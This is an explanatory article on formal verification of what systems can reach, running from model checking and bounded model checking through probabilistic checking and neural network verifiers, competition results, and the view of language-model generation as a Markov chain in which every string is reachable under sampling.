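# Formal verification of what a deployed neural system can reach

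## Reachability and model checking

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out mostly by computer, to establish what a system can and cannot do. Model checking is the branch that relies on search. An engineer describes a system as a set of states with steps between them and writes down a property. A program then searches the states the system can reach for one that breaks the property. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) credits Clarke and Emerson with coining the term "model checking" in the early 1980s. Intel and IBM later built their own model checkers to look for errors in chip designs.

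The simplest question is about reachability, or whether the system can ever enter a state with a stated property. Engineers have long asked this about circuits and network protocols, and researchers now ask it about neural networks, the trained numerical functions behind image classifiers and chatbots. For example, they ask whether a controller can ever output a given command, or whether a chatbot can ever print a given sentence or, though this is harder to define, come to hold a given belief.

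### States, steps and labels

A transition system consists of a set of states, the starting states among them, and the allowed steps between states. Biere and colleagues add a labelling function, which labels each state with the statements that are true in it. A path is a sequence of states that follows the allowed steps, and a state is reachable if some path leads to it from a starting state.

Their running example has two processes competing for one shared resource. Two bits describe the state, one per process, with 1 meaning that the process is using the resource. The system starts in 00. From there it can step to 01 or 10, and from either of those it can only step back to 00. No step leads to 11, so three of the four states are reachable.

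"The two processes never use the resource at the same time" is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. Checking it is a reachability question, because the property holds exactly when no state with the label "both in use" is reachable. A liveness property claims that something good eventually happens. A run that alternates between 00 and 10 forever violates liveness because it never lets the other process in. Unlike a safety violation, this failure cannot be shown by any finite piece of the run.

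To check the safety property, a program can start at 00, list the states one step away, test their labels, and repeat this from each new state until it finds no more. Here it stops after three states, none of them 11, so the property holds. If the system also had a faulty step from 10 to 11, the same search would find the path 00, 10, 11. This path is a witness, a concrete run that shows the bad state is reachable, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

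Model checking is difficult because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. An n-bit counter, for example, has about n components but 2ⁿ states. Early model checkers listed states one at a time and could handle only a few million. Later ones stored sets of states as logical formulas, which let them check systems with 10²⁰ or more states, but only when the formulas stayed small.

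### Proofs, witnesses and "unknown"

A model checker has three possible outcomes, as defined in the *Call for Participation* for SV-COMP, a yearly competition between programs that verify other programs. "True" means that no path violates the specification, and "false" means that some path does. "Unknown" means that the tool could not decide, crashed, or ran out of time or memory.

A verification method is sound if its "proved" verdicts and its bounds are never wrong for the system it models. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite answer. Exhaustive search of a small finite system is both. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but incomplete, so soundness alone does not make a method useful.

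A model-checking result holds only for the system it models. *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* (Lamport, 2018) describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services checked the design of the database DynamoDB. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, and the shortest run showing the bug had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. Colleagues usually ask the engineers how they know that the running code matches the verified design, and they answer, "we do not know". The proof covered a few hundred lines of precise description, from which someone still had to write the code.

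### One run against every run

A single run is enough to show that a state is reachable. Anyone can replay this witness, whether it was found by exhaustive search, guesswork or accident. Proving that a state is unreachable is much harder, because the argument must cover every run, including those nobody thought of. Even after a million runs without a failure, the next one may fail.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on a round of a software verification competition with 36,402 tasks for C programs. The competition's rules treat violations and proofs of correctness differently. A second set of tools checks the evidence that the verifiers produce, with 1.5 minutes of processor time to confirm a violation and 5 minutes to confirm a proof. Every category has a standard file format for evidence of a violation, but several, including the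 one for memory safety, have none for evidence of correctness. A verifier loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, and gains 1 or 2 for a right answer.

One way to prove that a property holds in every run without listing the runs is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every allowed step preserves. In the two-process system, "not both in use" is an inductive invariant. It holds in 00, and no step from 00, 01 or 10 leads to 11, so it holds throughout every run. With the faulty step in place, the proof fails at 10, as it should. The proof can also fail when the property is true, because the step that breaks it may start from a state that the system never enters. In that case the check has produced neither a proof nor a witness, and somebody has to find a stronger invariant.

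Another method, abstraction, replaces the system with a smaller model that merges many real states into one. If the model allows everything the real system can do, a proof that the model is safe also applies to the real system. A counterexample found in the model may not apply, because the model may also allow runs that the real system cannot produce. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes the usual remedy, in which the tool replays each counterexample on the real system and refines the abstraction if the counterexample is spurious.

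### Checking up to a horizon

Bounded model checking gives up on covering every run in full and covers the beginning of every run instead. The user picks a horizon k, the maximum number of steps the check covers. The tool writes one large logical formula whose solutions are exactly the runs that reach a bad state within k steps, and hands it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. For the faulty two-process system and k = 2, the formula is:

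I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ (p(s₀) ∨ p(s₁) ∨ p(s₂))

The formula is true when s₀ is a starting state, each state leads to the next by an allowed step, and at least one of the three states has the bad property p. The values 00, 10, 11 satisfy it and are the witness. If no values satisfy the formula, no run reaches a bad state within two steps, and the user can raise the step limit k and try again. Biere and colleagues found that the method was faster than its main rival at the time for limits up to about 60 to 80 steps.

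With k = 1 the same faulty system passes. The result is correct, since no run reaches 11 in one step, but it does not show what happens at the second step. Longer horizons have the same limitation in principle. A 32-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one at each step reaches the all-ones state at step 4,294,967,295. If that state is labeled "bad", a check to 80 steps finds no violation, and neither would a check to 80 million.

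If a check finds no violation within k steps, the result extends to all later steps once k reaches the completeness threshold, the number of steps after which further search can find nothing new. For a safety property, the threshold is the smallest number of steps within which every reachable state can be reached. It is one step for the correct two-process system, so a clean check at k = 1 is a full proof, and two steps for the system with the fault. The threshold is hard to compute exactly for realistic systems, but Biere and colleagues suggest an upper bound that is easier to compute, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. For the counter, the threshold and this bound are both 2³² − 1, so knowing the threshold would not help much.

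### Adding probabilities

So far, a step has been either allowed or not. A Markov chain assigns each step a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. The probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1, and the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

At each step, a toy generator emits "ok" with probability 0.90, "bad" with probability 0.01 or "stop" with probability 0.09. Both "bad" and "stop" end the run. These probabilities are the same at every step, so three states are enough to model it: still running, ended with "bad", and ended with "stop". How likely is the generator to reach "bad" within three steps?

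It can emit "bad" at once, with probability 0.01. It can emit "ok" and then "bad", with probability 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. Or it can emit "ok" twice and then "bad", with probability 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The total is

0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 = 0.0271.

"Bad is reachable" is true, with the one-word run "bad" as its witness. "Bad has probability below 0.05 within three steps" is also true. Two people who each quote a different one of these statements about a real system can leave opposite impressions, though both are correct.

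Claims of both kinds fit into PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, which attaches a probability bound to a statement about runs. PRISM's *Property Specification*, from the manual of a widely used probabilistic model checker, explains the operators in plain words. F, "eventually", holds for a run if the property becomes true at some point along it. G, "always", holds if the property is true in every state of the run. Either can carry a horizon, as in F≤3. The claims about the generator then become:

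- P>0 [ F bad ]: "bad" is reachable.
- P<0.05 [ F≤3 bad ]: the probability of "bad" within three steps is below 0.05.
- P≥0.95 [ G≤3 ¬bad ]: with probability at least 0.95, the first three steps stay clear of "bad" (¬ means "not").

Without a horizon, the sum has no last term, so the checker solves an equation instead. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the general procedure in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*. The tool first finds the states from which the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1, then solves a set of linear equations for the rest. Here only the running state is left. If x is the probability of ever reaching "bad" from it, then x = 0.90x + 0.01, which gives x = 0.1, nearly four times the three-step probability. The bound of 0.05 holds up to six steps, where the probability is about 0.047, and fails at seven, where it is about 0.052.

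An event with probability 1 need not happen on every run. The generator eventually stops with probability 1, but a run that emits "ok" forever is still possible, with probability zero. For reachability in a Markov chain, this distinction disappears, and "bad" has probability zero of ever being reached exactly when it is unreachable. This is because any run that reaches "bad" does so in finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and the product of those probabilities is positive.

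Exact calculation of this kind has handled large models with regular structure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with chains of more than 10¹⁰ states. Where exact calculation fails, statistical model checking simulates many runs and returns an estimate with a stated margin of error. It needs much less computation but handles rare events poorly. A tester who samples the toy generator 100 times, for three steps each, has about a 6 per cent chance of never seeing "bad".

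### Networks and language models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training determines these weights, which usually stay fixed when the network is in use. The network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear operation. One such evaluation is called a forward pass.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, define a language model as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. A forward pass of the network produces these probabilities, and a separate decoding rule uses them to pick a token. The program appends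 that token to the text and runs the network again. The state of the model is the prefix, which consists of the prompt (the starting text) and the tokens generated so far. With tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, the number of possible prefixes soon becomes too large to enumerate.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, often after an adjustment by a number called the temperature. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the network produced them. Lower temperatures shift weight towards the likeliest tokens and higher ones spread it out. (The arithmetic is to raise each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescale so that they sum to 1.)

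The decoding rule is easy to overlook, and it can change the verdict. Here is the toy generator under four rules:

| Decoding rule | "bad" at each step | "bad" within three steps | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | yes, unreachable |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | yes |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0271 | yes |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.0741 | 0.1630 | no |

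The underlying probabilities are the same in every row. Under greedy decoding, the generator always emits "ok", so "bad" is unreachable. At temperature 2, the bound of 0.05 fails by a wide margin.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety tests of chatbots, using a small tree of possible replies to one prompt. The greedy reply is a harmless refusal, so a test that checks only that reply marks the prompt as safe. But the probability of reaching a harmful reply, summed over the other branches, is 0.28. This analysis also needs a labelling function to classify replies as harmful or harmless. For language models this function is often another trained model, whereas in the two-process system it only had to read two bits.

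### What a claim ranges over

No one can check the claim "the model can output X" until the speaker specifies which inputs, random choices, time limit and environment it covers.

A claim about inputs may concern a single prompt or every prompt of a certain kind. A transition system represents different inputs as different starting states. When a model has several starting states, PRISM returns "true" for a probability bound only if the bound holds from all of them. When asked for a number, it returns the range of values across them.

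Once the input is fixed, the random choices are the sampler's picks. A claim about these choices can be that some run reaches the state, that no run does, or that the probability of reaching it stays under a limit. The claim can cover a finite horizon or an endless run, and the results for the toy generator differed between the two.

A system's surroundings are whatever it interacts with while it runs, such as a user's replies, other programs or the order in which a computer schedules its tasks. Kwiatkowska and Parker distinguish surroundings whose behaviour has known probabilities, which can go into the chain like any other random step, from surroundings whose behaviour is unknown. They model the unknown kind with nondeterminism, which means listing the possible actions without assigning them probabilities. In security work, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note, those actions are the moves open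 to an attacker. A bound has to hold for every way of choosing the actions, so the tool computes a minimum and a maximum.

Suppose a user may restart the toy generator whenever it emits "stop". If the user never restarts it, the probability of ever reaching "bad" is 0.1, as before. If the user always restarts it, a run can end only at "bad", so the probability is 1. A checker that doesn't know how often the user will restart the generator can report only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 1.

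A resource bound is a stated limit on steps, memory, messages, input length, numerical precision or queries, and a claim made under it covers only behavior within that limit. A limit on input length makes the set of possible prompts finite, and a limit on messages caps how often the environment can intervene. Limits on the checker can prevent it from reaching a verdict, but they don't affect how safe the program is. The verifiers in the 2026 competition had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task, and a tool that hit those limits returned "unknown".

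It also matters whether the running system enforces the bound or the analyst chose it. If the operator of the toy generator cuts every run off after three words and allows no restarts, then 0.0271 is the probability of ever reaching "bad". If the analyst stopped at three words only for lack of time, the probability for the system in use could be as high as 0.1.

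## Computing the outputs of small networks

The program in the two-process example could list all four states. A controller with two inputs, each anywhere between 0 and 1, has far too many possible inputs to list. A neural network verifier therefore starts from the whole set of inputs and computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from it. This is abstraction again. A computed set without bad outputs proves the property, but a bad output in the set may be one the real network never produces. Most work in the field goes into making the computed set smaller.

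### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Most of the networks below use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their non-linear operation. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of these units are enough to show how a verifier computes bounds:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1.

The two differences are negatives of each other, so at most one unit is above zero at a time, and y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The largest possible value of y is 1.

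The method that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and so does x₂ − x₁. After the ReLUs both values lie in [0, 1], so their sum y lies in [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is sound, but it is twice the true maximum. For y to reach 2, x₁ − x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method can't rule this out because intervals don't record that both units depend on the same two inputs.

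Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit between two straight lines. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Then, for any slope α from 0 to 1,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1 it is (z + 1)/2. (A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation, because its output is then exactly z or exactly 0.) Adding the upper lines of the two units gives

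y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact. It isn't always. Change the second unit, so that the network is now

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

As before, both units have inputs between −1 and 1, intervals give y ≤ 2, and the true maximum is 1. But this time the two upper lines add up to x₁ + ½, so the tightest bound they give is y ≤ 1.5.

### Branch and bound

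A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the first network, it can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so this argument shows that y ≤ 1 using only intervals.

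The second network takes one more split:

- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit outputs exactly x₁ − x₂, but the upper line for the second still allows a total of 1.5. The verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1.
  - If that is positive or zero, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.
  - If it is negative, y = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

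The proof needs only three cases, although two units have four combinations of signs. The method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for each case, drops the case as soon as the bounds prove the claim, and splits only the others. It also tests concrete inputs along the way. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, testing x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have immediately given a counterexample.

Once the signs of all the units are fixed, the network is a linear function and the verifier can compute its maximum exactly. So, leaving aside rounding error, branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. But the number of cases is a problem, since a network with 300 units whose signs are all uncertain has 2³⁰⁰ sign combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

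Probably no method can quickly decide, for every ReLU network, exactly whether it can reach a given set of outputs. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows of such a method. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cite the result and add that, after a decade of significant advances, obstacles still prevent verification methods from handling very large networks.

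*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino that turns logical formulas into ReLU networks. For the clause "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if the clause is broken, meaning all three are false, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, and some more to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1, the network can reach the output "no broken clauses" exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true. A complete verifier for ReLU networks is therefore also a SAT solver, which is why verification is difficult. Such problems can still be manageable in practice, as three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables each.

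### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP has compared network verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025 and 2026 the organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness, meaning that every image within a small distance of a given one gets the same label. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

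α,β-CROWN won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes α to tighten its bounds. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 per cent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 94 per cent, in 2026, on a larger set with some harder problems added. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with 3,108 problems solved.

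These totals depend heavily on the mix of problems. In both years 1,080 of them concerned networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The results of α,β-CROWN on single benchmarks in 2025 vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
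| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 100% |

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, is among those with a perfect score, so the number of parameters alone doesn't decide the outcome. This is partly because some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel vary. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, by contrast, leave out the images for which simple linear bounds already gave a proof, so a random image would probably be easier than the table suggests. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's share rose to 80 per cent in 2026.

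Konstantin Kaulen's experiment for the 2026 competition had no such filter. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, and it failed to reach a verdict within 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems. He had trained these networks specifically to be easy to verify, yet one that labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly had a proof of robustness for only 66 per cent. Timeouts affected 6.6 per cent of its images, so they cannot account for most of that gap.

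Attention layers are the part of this work closest to language models, since nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist largely of attention layers. An attention layer computes weights from its input and multiplies them by other values that depend on the same input. A verifier has to bound these products and the exponentials used to compute the weights, as well as the ReLUs. The attention benchmark uses two small vision transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads each. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times their size. The benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers and heads and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to analyse. Each problem lets every colour value in a 32 × 32 image change by at most 1/255. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 cases, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No tool found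 a counterexample, since the designers had removed the images that a standard attack could break.

The competition also has a text benchmark, safeNLP, which uses questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and medical queries. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units on the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence. α,β-CROWN got a perfect score, proving the property for 433 boxes and refuting it for 647. This score is limited evidence about how the system handles text, because the proofs don't cover the language model, a new rewording could land outside the box, and a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

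### Wrong verdicts

For most of these problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a wrong "proved" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, a benchmark by the α,β-CROWN team, tests for such errors with problems whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. In 2025, all 50 of its problems had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found one for every problem, but CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 problems and NeuralSAT for 12.

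The number of wrong verdicts in 2025 depends on how strictly one checks the counterexamples. The organisers reran each one on their own machine. They counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track when they required an exact violation of the property, and 495 when they used a tolerance of one millionth to allow for rounding differences between machines. Of the 495, 437 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and is not claimed to be sound. The tolerance also changed the ranking on CIFAR-100. There, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems had both. Neither tool lost points under the strict rule and NNV came first, but under the tolerant rule NNV had 19 wrong proofs and came last.

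As a compromise, the organisers decided that in 2026 a counterexample that misses by up to one ten-thousandth in the output would still earn points but would no longer count as evidence against another tool's proof. The winner had one wrong or unsupported answer that year, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool, Agate, had 955. Agate's author attributes its total partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The competition does not yet require a tool to back up a "proved" verdict with a proof that someone else can check, so anyone who relies on such a verdict also has to trust the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

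### A network inside a control loop

All of this concerns a single forward pass, but a controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. At regular intervals the network receives the state of the plant (the physical system under control, such as a car or a spacecraft) and returns a command. The plant moves under that command until the next reading.

To verify the loop, a tool starts with the set of possible initial states. It bounds the commands the network can give anywhere in that set, then uses the plant's equations to compute a set containing every state the plant can reach one step later. The tool repeats this from each new set up to the horizon. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the system is safe up to the horizon.

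Each step starts from a set that is already too large, so errors can build up. Take a controller that pushes a position x back towards zero with the command u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which is just −x. Let the next position be x + 0.5u, which halves the distance to zero, and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The three ways of computing the range of x give:

| Method | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
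| Exact | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Linear bounds | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |

Intervals treat x and u as unrelated, so they allow the controller to push outward from x = 1. The computed range therefore grows by half at every step, while the real system settles. Linear bounds keep track of how u falls as x rises, up to an error of half the current range, so the computed range shrinks, although more slowly than the true range. Splitting the range at x = 0 would make the linear bounds exact.

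### Collision avoidance in the air

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard test case for both kinds of check. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the 186 problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

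A proof about one advisory does not establish that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on what happens after the pilot follows it. A related system, VerticalCAS, appears as a closed loop in ARCH-COMP, a yearly exercise in which research groups run their tools on shared problems. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each advisory it might have given a second earlier, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. In the test, the aircraft with the system starts 129 to 133 feet above the other aircraft, descending towards it at one of four speeds. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the range the advisory permits.

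With up to three choices every second, that can mean tens of thousands of sequences. The organisers therefore let tools fix the pilot's behaviour in advance. The pilot either always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both and agreed:

| Descent, feet per second | Middle choice | "Worst" choice |
|---|---|---|
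| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the verdict depends entirely on the assumption about the pilot. Even the "worst" column does not fully cover the original requirement, because the acceleration that looks worst over the next second may lead to better advice later. The networks could hardly have prevented the result in the last row, since a pilot who pulled up from the start as hard as the benchmark allows would still be less than 98 feet from the other aircraft after two seconds.

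### Other control loops

The 2026 round of ARCH-COMP had 12 benchmarks and 4 tools. Sasaki and colleagues describe the controllers as fairly simple, with at most 1,000 neurons, 5 hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools proved or refuted most of the problems they attempted, and several results took only a few seconds. But the list of solved problems had barely changed since 2025, and the main progress was that one tool, JuliaReach, had become faster.

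In the quadrotor benchmark, a drone with 12 state variables has to reach a set altitude and stay there. Simulations had suggested that the controller was correct, but the difficulty of proving it depended heavily on the choice of tool. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of the six dimensions that vary, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

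Nobody has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark in full, though it has only four state variables and a small network. In an attempt using CORA, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time".

Training can greatly affect how long verification takes. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The designers trained two controllers with the same architecture, one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at a time. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2 seconds. An engineer who wants a proof is therefore better off planning for it before training.

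### Dividing the state space into cells

Another approach divides the state space into a fixed grid of cells. For each cell, the tool bounds the commands the network can give there, works out which cells the plant could be in one step later, and records a transition to each. The result is a finite transition system that an ordinary model checker can search.

The controller that halves x needs only four cells, each half a unit wide. The sign of x is fixed within each cell, so the command is known exactly. States in the outer cell from 0.5 to 1 always move to the inner cell from 0 to 0.5, and states in the inner cell stay there. The negative side is the same. The search ends after these few steps and shows that x stays within ±0.5 indefinitely after the first step. The grid cannot show that x keeps getting closer to zero, because it records only that states in each inner cell stay in that cell.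 Smaller cells would narrow the range further, but more of them would be needed.

An inductive invariant can also prove safety over an unlimited number of steps, without a grid. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, networks define a supposedly safe region of the state space, and the verifier has to check whether the region contains no forbidden state and no step leads out of it. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems had two to six state variables.

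### The conditions behind these results

These successes depend on conditions that a small controller can meet, including a known model of the plant. The ARCH-COMP tools receive the plant's equations in full, and a change to the model can reverse the result. For example, immrax cannot represent a controller that acts only at intervals, so it treats the network as reacting continuously. On the single pendulum benchmark it found a violation, while the other three tools proved the property for the controller as specified.

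The tools also assume that the controller can measure the plant's state, which the network in ARCH-COMP receives directly. A camera makes verification harder, because the verifier would have to account for every image the camera might produce in a given situation. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, researchers avoided this by putting a second network in front of it, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. That reduces the input to four numbers, and six tools solved all 60 problems in 2025. The proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate, which may not include every image a real camera would produce.

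The property has to be written as a set of inequalities over the inputs and outputs, which is easy for "the gap stays above 100 feet" but hard for "the reply is harmful." Linear inequalities are preferable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on the docking benchmark to its safety rule, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target and so involves squares and square roots.

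Finally, there must be few dimensions to divide. With 10 cells per dimension, the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give 10⁵, or 100,000 cells, and a computer can work through them all. Many language models with around 7 billion parameters represent each token internally as a list of 4,096 numbers. A grid with 10 cells for each number would have 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells. Even two cells for each would give about 10¹²³³, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Linear bounds do not need a grid and can handle thousands of inputs when the question concerns a small box around one image. But covering every state that a large model might be in would take an astronomical number of such boxes, unless the bounds stayed tight over far larger ones.

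## Language generation as a Markov chain

A checker can use the prefix as the state instead of the thousands of numbers inside a language model. The prefix determines the probability of every possible next token, so text generation is a Markov chain, like the toy generator but far larger. The methods for Markov chains therefore apply in principle, but a checker can visit only a small part of this chain, and its answer is less useful the more probability it leaves out.

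### The prefix as the state

The next step depends only on the current state because the state is the whole prefix, including any text from pages earlier that may affect the next word. The weights stay fixed and the sampler makes a fresh draw at each step, so any two runs with the same prefix have the same probabilities from there on.

The chain is finite because the vocabulary is finite and the model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the strings of up to K tokens. Each step adds a token to the end of the string and, if the string already has K tokens, drops the oldest one.

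A model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this size, prompted it with all 14 strings and recorded the full table of transition probabilities. From 010, for example, the model can move only to 100 or 101. The same table for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

Checking a fixed prompt over a short horizon requires only part of the table, but that part is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)⁸ = 10⁴⁰ ways to continue a prompt for eight tokens. A computer that checked a billion continuations per second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe to check them all. The compact formulas that help with circuits are of little use here, because finding out what can follow each prefix takes a forward pass.

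Until the context window fills up, a run never returns to an earlier prefix, and each prefix has only one predecessor, so the chain is a tree up to that point. One pass from the leaves back to the prompt then gives the exact probability of a property, without solving a system of equations.

### Why every string is reachable

A language model's forward pass ends with a score z for each token, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

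pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For three tokens with scores of 5, 1 and −10, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0000003. The last one is tiny but positive, because the exponential of any number is positive.

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. In exact arithmetic, then, plain sampling can produce every string within the horizon from every prompt. (Computers round. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, show that in attention layers, which also use softmax, the exponential of anything below about −103 becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic.)

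This makes the yes-or-no question of reachability trivial. For any string X that fits within the horizon, "X is reachable" is true of every softmax language model, even one with random weights. Safety training can make a harmful reply less likely, but under plain sampling it can't make the reply unreachable. Eight tokens in a row with probability 0.0000003 each have a joint probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵³. In practice, nobody will ever see that string, but it is reachable in the same sense as the model's most likely reply.

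Without a horizon, even the probability can be uninformative. The chain that Zekri and colleagues describe has no stopping state, and they prove that it settles into the same long-run distribution from any prompt. Every full window has positive probability in that distribution, so a sampler that ran forever would produce every string of up to K tokens with probability 1, though this could take extremely long. Their 14-state model settled after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but it had not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. Deployed chatbots stop at an end-of-text token or a length limit, so realistic questions have a horizon.

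All this depends on softmax. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) proposes replacing it with a function that can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. More commonly, zeros come from changing the decoding rule without changing the network.

### Greedy and truncated decoding

Under greedy decoding, each prefix has exactly one possible next token, so the tree of continuations from a given prompt is a single path. Eight forward passes determine which eight-token string the model produces, and every other string of that length is unreachable from that prompt. Finding which prompts lead to a given output is harder, because there are far too many prompts to run.

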